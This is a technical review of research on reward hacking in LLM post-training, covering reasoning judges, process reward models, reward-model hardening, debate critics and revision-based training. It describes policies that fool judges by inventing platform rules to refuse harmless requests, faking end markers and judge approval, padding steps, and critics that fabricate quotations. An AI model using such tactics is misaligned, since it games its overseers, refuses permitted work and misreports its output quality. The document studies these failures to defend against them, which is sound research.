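At Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against both kinds of judge. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to train judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's reasoning along with its score. They then trained with GRPO, in which a judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$ earned

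$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 for an invalid output. A judge that was three points off still earned 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, and malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold evaluator to score their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The policies gamed the answer-only judges. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with that judge didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

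With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The usual test for gaming is whether the gold score falls, so these judges passed. But when the researchers read the outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that the policy had learned to refuse requests.

One user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy replied that "platform policy" prevented it from writing essays or any other text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, and added a comment saying that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Finally, it invented usage rules that banned essays, word counts and questions about habits. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100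 outputs they inspected.

In its written reasoning on this example, the gold evaluator treated the invented policy as real, called the refusal correct and gave it a 9. Its prompt had told it to check for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate them as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt to target this pattern and added rules to the system prompt, but the evaluator still failed to detect it. There was no opposing critic to point out that the policy was invented.

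The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1. On hard prompts, including software engineering and mathematics problems, the policy won 39.1% against o3-mini. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

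A second Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the hard-prompt comparisons. The policy inserted false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praised its own answer, and made up user requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to prefer the answer that met them.

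The judges' accuracy doesn't explain why some led to open gaming and others to an exploit that also fooled the gold evaluator. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with written scoring criteria | 0.897 | Fell |
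| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, copied from the gold evaluator, then GRPO | 0.859 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, copied from the gold evaluator, then GRPO | 0.893 | Rose |

The judge that agreed most with the gold evaluator was an answer-only judge that used the evaluator's scoring criteria, and policies still gamed it. The gold score kept rising only with judges that had learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. Gaming was worse with a judge that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens than with one that used about 200, and on average neither did as well as the judge that used nearly 1,000. Learning from the gold evaluator's reasoning was not enough for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. Its policies' gold scores still fell, though less sharply than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

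Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning can matter more than supervising its verdicts. This is likely because a judge that copies the gold evaluator's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so the same answers will fool both. If so, better supervision makes the judge a closer copy of the gold evaluator, which is useful only if that evaluator is sound. Refusing to write a harmless essay is a failure by any ordinary standard, so the rising gold score in this experiment measured how well the exploit worked.

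### A contrary result in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories, and answer-only judges did better than reasoning judges. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. It gave verdicts without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts on about 21,800 pairs of stories to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdicts. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the same verdicts but gave them no reasoning to copy.

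The policies trained with online direct preference optimization, so at each step the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and the judge chose the winner. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on the fixed pairs at every size. But in policy training, answer-only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

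The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. When both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. At those peaks, the gold evaluator would prefer a story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge about 71% of the time. The other policy's gold rating then fell to 501, so the gold evaluator would prefer a story from its peak to one from the end about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two evaluators' scales aren't comparable, but a gold rating that falls while the judge's rating rises is the pattern expected from reward gaming.

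Across the eight settings, policies fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training with reasoning judges, compared with 60 points with answer-only judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Stronger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't test this. Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to a better policy. A judge saved after 250 steps of its own training, with 79.2% accuracy, led to a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

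These results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse. Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the uncertainty interval for the peak gap excluded zero in only five of the eight settings. They also had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the policies' peaks. It chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to the half expected by chance.

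High gold ratings didn't guarantee varied writing, either. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise a line that appears in both.

The table sets out the main differences between the two studies.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
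| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring | Trained Qwen3-32B, which gives only a verdict |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copying the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online preference optimization, about 460 steps |
| Judges with the higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Answer-only |

Much of the conflict comes from how the reasoning judges were trained. The story-writing study trained its reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and policies openly gamed the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way. In both studies, the better-rated policies came from the judges that most resembled the gold evaluator. In one study, these were reasoning judges that had copied a reasoning evaluator. In the other, they were answer-only judges from the same model family as an answer-only evaluator. Raychev and colleagues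 suggest that preferences shared by the judge and the evaluator may explain part of their result, but neither study tested this. Having people rate both sets of outputs would test it directly.

Results for the answer-only judges are harder to reconcile, since policies trained with them collapsed in one study and mostly held their ratings in the other. The shorter runs may partly explain this difference. They may also have ended too early for an exploit like the invented usage policy, which took at least 700 steps to emerge, although steps aren't equivalent across the two studies.

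Both studies show that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts its performance in training. They also show that a rising gold score is weak evidence of quality when the gold evaluator may share the judge's errors. A test of edits would have the same problem if the critic and the gold evaluator were closely related models.

### Exploits of step-by-step rewards

In mathematics, researchers can use the known answer as the gold evaluator, and persuasive text can't change it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used known answers to test process reward models, which judge each step of a solution as well as the result. They trained three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another also marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the third wrote a rationale before marking each step. The training labels came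 from a larger model that checked every solution 16 times, with a majority vote on each step. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against each judge's final verdict.

Without rules on the format of a solution, the policy gamed all three judges. It attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The policy took 50 to 100 training steps to game the two judges that examined individual steps of a solution, including the one that wrote rationales. It took about 400 to game the verdict-only judge.

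The researchers then gave no reward to any solution that had more than one answer or any text after the answer. With this rule, the policy rewarded by the judge that wrote rationales averaged 41.1% on three test sets, compared with 34.0% for the judge that only marked steps and 33.5% for the verdict-only judge. A policy rewarded by checking the known answers reached 38%, and one given random rewards stayed at its starting accuracy of 29.7%. Rationales made the reward more useful, but only after a simple program blocked an exploit that the judge had missed despite writing them.

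Adding the marks for individual steps to the reward created two more exploits. One version of the reward was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,v,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps marked correct, $n$ is the total number of steps and $v$ is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. The policy responded by padding its solutions with extra steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training, but later took 39 steps over it and spread simple additions across several of them. If one step is wrong in each version, the padding raises the reward by only about 0.01. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of solutions, so when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, even a difference this small can determine which ones training favours.

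Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution then earned 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step earned 1. The policy learned to put entire solutions into a single step.

Better step judgements would not have removed either incentive, because the fault was in the formula that turned the judgements into a reward. Training a model to imitate a corrected solution avoids this problem, because it doesn't require turning the correction into a number. But if a score is used to choose which corrections to keep, the formula for that score can create similar incentives.

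### Hardening the scalar reward model

Comparing edits with an unprotected scalar reward model would make edits look better than they should, because developers can also make scalar models harder to game. One method changes the last layer of the model, which computes the score as $r = w^\top h$. Here $h$ is a vector that represents the question and answer inside the network, and $w$ is a vector of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited $w$ without any further training. They collected pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed answer, written to exploit it, to a sound one. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the difference between the two answers' vectors, which gave a direction associated with that flaw. With $P$ as the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

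$$w' = w - \alpha P w.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the effect of those directions on the score, and a larger value reverses it. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so all of their edited models penalised features that the originals had rewarded.

They tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of flaw, including fake authority and the removal of necessary caveats. For the flaws that the edit targeted, the share of pairs in which the sound answer scored higher rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than with the stronger of two fine-tuning methods. On the other flaws, three of the eight models got worse, by at most 1.9 points. But the researchers didn't train any policies against the edited models, so this gain, too, was measured only on fixed answers.

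Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a new policy against a repaired reward model. The policy wrote a counsellor's replies to patients, and the original reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. To repair the model, the researchers added about 15,000 pairs showing exploits from an earlier run to the original 30,000 or so training examples, then retrained it. The retrained model was about as accurate as before on its test set (78.6% compared with 78.5%), but the new policy gamed it too, mostly in new ways.

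Their main method, Dynalize, corrects the reward while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller judge checks every answer against the list. An answer that shows $m$ of the listed habits gets the reward model's score minus $0.5m$. A penalty is dropped from the list once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

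They tried this on counselling and on creative writing, with separate benchmarks to measure quality.

| Training reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Writing, peak | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties raised the peaks and made the decline after them much smaller. The penalties can't prevent a habit from forming, because the language model has to detect it in the answers first.

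Part of the improvement in the counselling result may reflect the preferences of GLM 5.2, which both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. The decline under the reward model alone is better supported, because scores from a different judge, Kimi K3, also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54.

The model that writes the penalties is a critic, even though the policy receives only a lower score. Showing that proposing edits is the better use of a critic would therefore require edits to beat both a plain reward model and one with a critic that adds penalties throughout training.

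## Does an opposing critic stop a model from fooling its judge?

Debate training adds a critic that argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. In a large experiment on mathematics, the critic kept a weaker judge reliable for much longer, but the critic also learned to fool the judge. The critics in this research argue against answers but do not propose edits, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics that do.

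### Two players and a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. They hoped that a person who can't judge an answer directly could still judge an argument about it between two capable models, and that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear improvement. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about long texts, half of them wrong answers. Training models to defend assigned answers can improve a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't train a model to write better answers.

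In the more recent design, the policy writes its own answer, the critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. If the policy earns a reward of $r$, the critic earns $1-r$, so neither can gain except at the other's expense. Let $J(x,y,c)$ be the probability that the judge accepts answer $y$ to question $x$ after reading critique $c$. With perfect play on both sides, the policy would choose

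$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_c J(x,y,c),$$

the answer that best survives the strongest attack. When a fixed judge writes its own critique, an exploit that works once keeps working. Here, the reward for an exploit falls as soon as the critic learns to expose it. But the formula contains only the judge's opinion, so the strongest attack is the most persuasive one, whether or not it is true.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this design on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. Except in one comparison run, they used the correct final answers only to measure the results. The judge could solve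 about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

One model played both the policy and the critic, under different prompts. The judge saw only the finished text, not the model's private reasoning in either role. The judge voted eight times on each answer, so six votes in favour gave the policy a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding it.

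To detect gaming, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - ag}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,g(1-g)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $g$ is the share that are correct, and $b$ is the share that are both. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of about 0. Plain accuracy would hide some gaming. If 73% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything is still about 73% accurate, but its MCC is close to 0.

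### Why the steadier judge matters most

Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A policy rewarded for matching the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

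The gain of two percentage points is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and had only one run with verified rewards. They calculated a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with a critic, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent.

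The steadier judge matters more than a higher peak because developers can use a peak only if they can tell when training has reached it. Those who train a model to write research plans have no list of correct answers, so they can't tell when quality has started to fall behind a rising reward. They need a method that keeps quality from dropping if they train for too long.

Some of the steadiness may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added the critic, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. At the same step, the policy facing a critic had probably changed less than the policy without one. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The policy also stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held steady long after that. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would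 help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

Without an opposing critic, the policy learned to insert comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The policy also wrote with unwarranted authority, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

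One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question asked how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes next and gave $2^7 = 128$. In fact, the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it after any number of the letters still on the pile. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and

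$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

After its answer, the policy wrote made-up approval from the critic and the judge, predicted an easy win and repeated that it was to be rewarded. The judge went through the same faulty argument and accepted it.

Exploits like this transfer easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, verified rewards led to much more overfitting than the judge's rewards did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a policy could learn to fool the judge on all problems by training on a few where the judge is easy to fool.

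With a critic present, the policy didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Some critiques were very good. In one problem about a minimum, the policy found a lower bound for a sum and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the relevant cubic has only one real root at that value, when the problem needs three. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. The critic didn't supply the correct minimum, and the policy received only the judge's votes, so training still favoured answers according to a score.

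### How the critic fools the judge

Without the word limits, the critic in the same experiment wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge tended to believe because of their length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, report in a blog post with the same title as the study that the policy's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. The word limits prevented the collapse but leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

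Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told only to argue against the answer. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording, for example asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

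The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the policy's solution, falsely saying that the policy had misread the question, and using bold text and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge, but it remained more reliable than an equally weak judge without a critic, and the policy's accuracy held up better.

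Letting the policy rebut the critic helped further. Training against the weakened judge then came close to the accuracy of training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The judge focused more on the mathematics, even though the policy's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. Rebuttals did not help with the normal judge.

Judges can be wrong in ways that still give the policy a useful reward. In a smaller experiment, also on competition mathematics, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). The policy's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of an unopposed policy and that of one trained on verified rewards, even though the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

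The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the debate included a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, it used a tactic that the researchers call a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, which left the policy nothing to rebut, and then declared it wrong in the final reply. The researchers blame the debate's rules, which rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong and let it speak last. They suggest penalising attacks that the policy can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

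The policy could keep improving because training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose that, with a hostile critic, the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Even though the judge rejects most correct answers, they still earn more on average than wrong ones. If the critic gets every answer rejected, all answers earn the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. That may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

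Wells and colleagues used a single random seed for the runs they report and put more work into the debate prompts than into the unopposed policy's prompts. The unopposed policy's accuracy also rose throughout, so there was no decline for the critic to prevent. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a policy can learn from a debate with a dishonest critic, but it provides little evidence about whether debate reduces gaming by the policy.

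Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, which they compare to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Their defence depends on developers discarding the critique at deployment and keeping only the policy's first answer. The same dishonesty would be more harmful in a critic that proposes edits, because when the policy learns from revisions, a false accusation can change the text it learns to write.

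Debate also depends on the policy and the critic both trying to win. If both were already misaligned, they could cooperate to deceive the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton start from models that are not misaligned enough to collude. In a mild test of misalignment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the policy to write convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the policy's peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. But when they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors.

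### Making the critic's claims checkable

An outside check can remove the reward for bluffing. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, in which the critic identifies one specific thing that is probably wrong with an answer. For a biography this is a factual claim, and for a program it is a test case. A separate validator then checks it. If the answer fails the check, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

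With $k$ for the item that the critic selects and $R(x,y,k)$ equal to 1 when the answer passes, training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; k \sim \pi_c}\big[R(x,y,k)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_c$ is the critic. An answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest check, so a critic that always found that check would make all the others unnecessary. Suppose a biography contains 30 claims and three are false. A random check finds a false claim 10% of the time, which leaves the policy with an average reward of 0.9. A perfect critic finds one every time, and the policy earns nothing until it has removed all three.

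Persuasive writing doesn't help this critic. For biographies, the validator checks that the disputed claim appears in the text and compares it with Wikipedia. An invented quotation would fail this check and earn nothing, whereas it could win a debate before a weak judge. The remaining weakness is that either player can benefit from the validator's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write eight-sentence biographies. FactScore, the share of an answer's factual claims that are correct, rose from 0.653 to 0.889 with RLAC, to 0.867 with a method that checks every claim, and to 0.723 with training on ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. RLAC made about 77,000 calls to the validator, while checking every claim took about 439,000. But the validator also came from FactScore, so the test couldn't reveal whether the policy had learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

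The researchers describe the ArmoRM result as reward gaming because the policy kept moving away from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy. For four-sentence biographies, FactScore even fell from 0.696 to 0.654. But ArmoRM rates more than accuracy, so the policy could have improved in ways that FactScore doesn't measure. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than the DeepMind experiment, where the judge's task was to assess the same correctness that the researchers measured.

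On programming problems, RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, while training on a scalar reward model lowered it to 49.1. The differences were smaller for a version of the model that could already follow instructions, whose average rose from 55.1 to 56.6 with RLAC and to 55.3 with the reward model.

Kenton and colleagues found that critics in debate could recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to accept them. They used the correct answers to train critics against solutions from a fixed model. A critic that had to classify each solution as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, while one that had to persuade a frozen judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. A validator that can test a critic's claim directly makes persuasion unnecessary, although many important tasks have no such validator.

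### Does the critic have to keep learning?

In DeepMind's early experiments, frozen critics performed about the same as no critic, or worse. Two other changes that might have helped the judge also failed. The policy gamed the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one than when it judged one at a time. Comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge preferred, but those preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. Asking the policy to write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse gaming.

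Wu and colleagues also found that a policy learns to avoid a frozen critic's attacks. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training. Their results for biographies show why this kind of evasion may not show up in a quality measure. The table gives the average number of facts per eight-sentence biography for a 4-billion-parameter model.

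| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| RLAC, random validator results | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| RLAC, frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| RLAC, critic that keeps training | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to the highest FactScore, but partly because the policy stated fewer facts. With a critic that kept training, the policy stated more correct facts than before and far fewer incorrect ones. Random validator results made the policy slightly worse than it was without training, which shows how much the method depends on an accurate validator.

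Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) reports a contrary result. To imitate debate training by sampling, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, along with many critiques of each solution. They then selected solutions that did well with a weaker judge. On code and formal proofs, stronger selection without a critic reduced accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic largely prevented this, and selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

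The conflict probably comes from how much the policy can learn. Picking the best of 20 solutions moves the output only about 2 nats from the starting policy, by Gao and colleagues' formula. Each selection affects only one question, so the policy can't discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. A fixed critic may be good enough under these conditions but still fail after many rounds of training. Arcadia Alignment notes that reinforcement learning may favour universal exploits that Arcadia's method can't detect.

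### When criticism helps an untrained judge

Critics don't help every judge, even before training rewards models for fooling the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles with known answers. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the weaker model then judged whether it was correct.

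The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from fewer mistaken acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 points, while mistaken rejections hardly changed. Reducing mistaken acceptances matters more for training, because they reward the policy for wrong answers. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent advocate for the solution didn't produce the same gain.

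In the critic-judge pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. When a 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A critic trained to bluff could easily fool such a judge.

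Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics test, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Developers can test both possibilities before training by comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's and seeing whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

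In these untrained debates, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. But rebuttals did help DeepMind's weakened judge during training. By then, the critic had learned to invent quotations, and the policy's rebuttal was the judge's only outside help in spotting them.

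## What happens when a model is trained on revised answers?

A policy trained on revised answers learns from the corrected text itself, whereas critics in debate influence the policy only through a judge's verdict. Researchers have trained policies on revisions since 2022, often with better results than training on a score alone. But most of them still used a score to choose among revisions, train the editor or weight the update, and few checked for gaming.

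### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on revisions and then on a score. They began with a model already trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, following one of 16 written principles each time. In one example, the model first explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and rewrote it to advise against doing so. The researchers then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate ordinary helpful answers and the revisions from all four rounds, without using a score to choose among the revisions.

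Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models found the model trained on revised answers less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found it less helpful than both of the other models.

The content of the critiques seems to have mattered little. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Every revision request included an instruction to remove harmful content, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

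In the second stage, the model trained on revised answers wrote pairs of answers, and another language model picked the less harmful one in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* reports that models overtrained in this stage added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". These phrases presumably raised the reward model's scores more than they helped users. Averaging the labels over several principles made the reward model more robust.

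This does not show that revisions are safe and scores are not, because reinforcement learning started from the model already trained on revisions. Any weakness could come from either stage or from the combination. Training on revisions made a single pass through a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning kept producing new answers and raising their scores. The two stages also used different models to revise and to judge, and only reinforcement learning used human preference labels.

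### Early work on edits and feedback

A model that learns by imitating revisions can go wrong even when it isn't trained to raise a score. Liu, Jia and colleagues reported an early case in *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022). They paired morally bad and good responses to the same situation and used a program to find the insertions, deletions and replacements that turned the bad response into the good one. They then trained a small GPT-2 model to make such edits. Its responses were often acceptable in general but had little to do with the situation.

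The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward came from a classifier that estimated whether a response fitted its context. On a set of short moral stories, human ratings rose from 4.37 to 5.26 out of 7 for coherence and from 3.80 to 4.85 for moral alignment. This fits Christiano's worry that an imitator may learn only the style of a correction. A score helped here, although the ratings don't show whether longer training would have undone the gain.

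Revising from written feedback also takes a capable model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 models of different sizes could remove up to three specified words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded at more than a negligible rate.

A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), introduced imitation learning from language feedback. A model reads its first answer and the feedback on it, then writes several revisions. A selection step keeps the revision that incorporates the most feedback, and the model trains on it. On summarisation, this worked better than training on human-written summaries. Adding comparisons between answers improved the results further and brought the model to human level.

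The selection step scores revisions on how closely they follow the feedback, which isn't the same as quality. If the feedback is mistaken, the step favours the revision that repeats the mistake most faithfully. The best results came from using feedback and comparisons together, so they don't support replacing comparisons with feedback.

### Preferring a light revision

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, used GPT-4-turbo as both editor and judge. In their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), GPT-4-turbo makes limited changes to improve the clarity, correctness and engagement of an answer from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The revision becomes the preferred answer in a pair with the original. For comparison, the researchers had Llama write two answers to each of the same 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo,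 under similar instructions, to pick the better one. A third dataset paired Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, to test whether any benefit came simply from using a stronger model's text.

Training on the revisions produced the best policy. It improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that correlates well with human rankings of models, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two answers in each pair, which means training reinforces fewer irrelevant differences.

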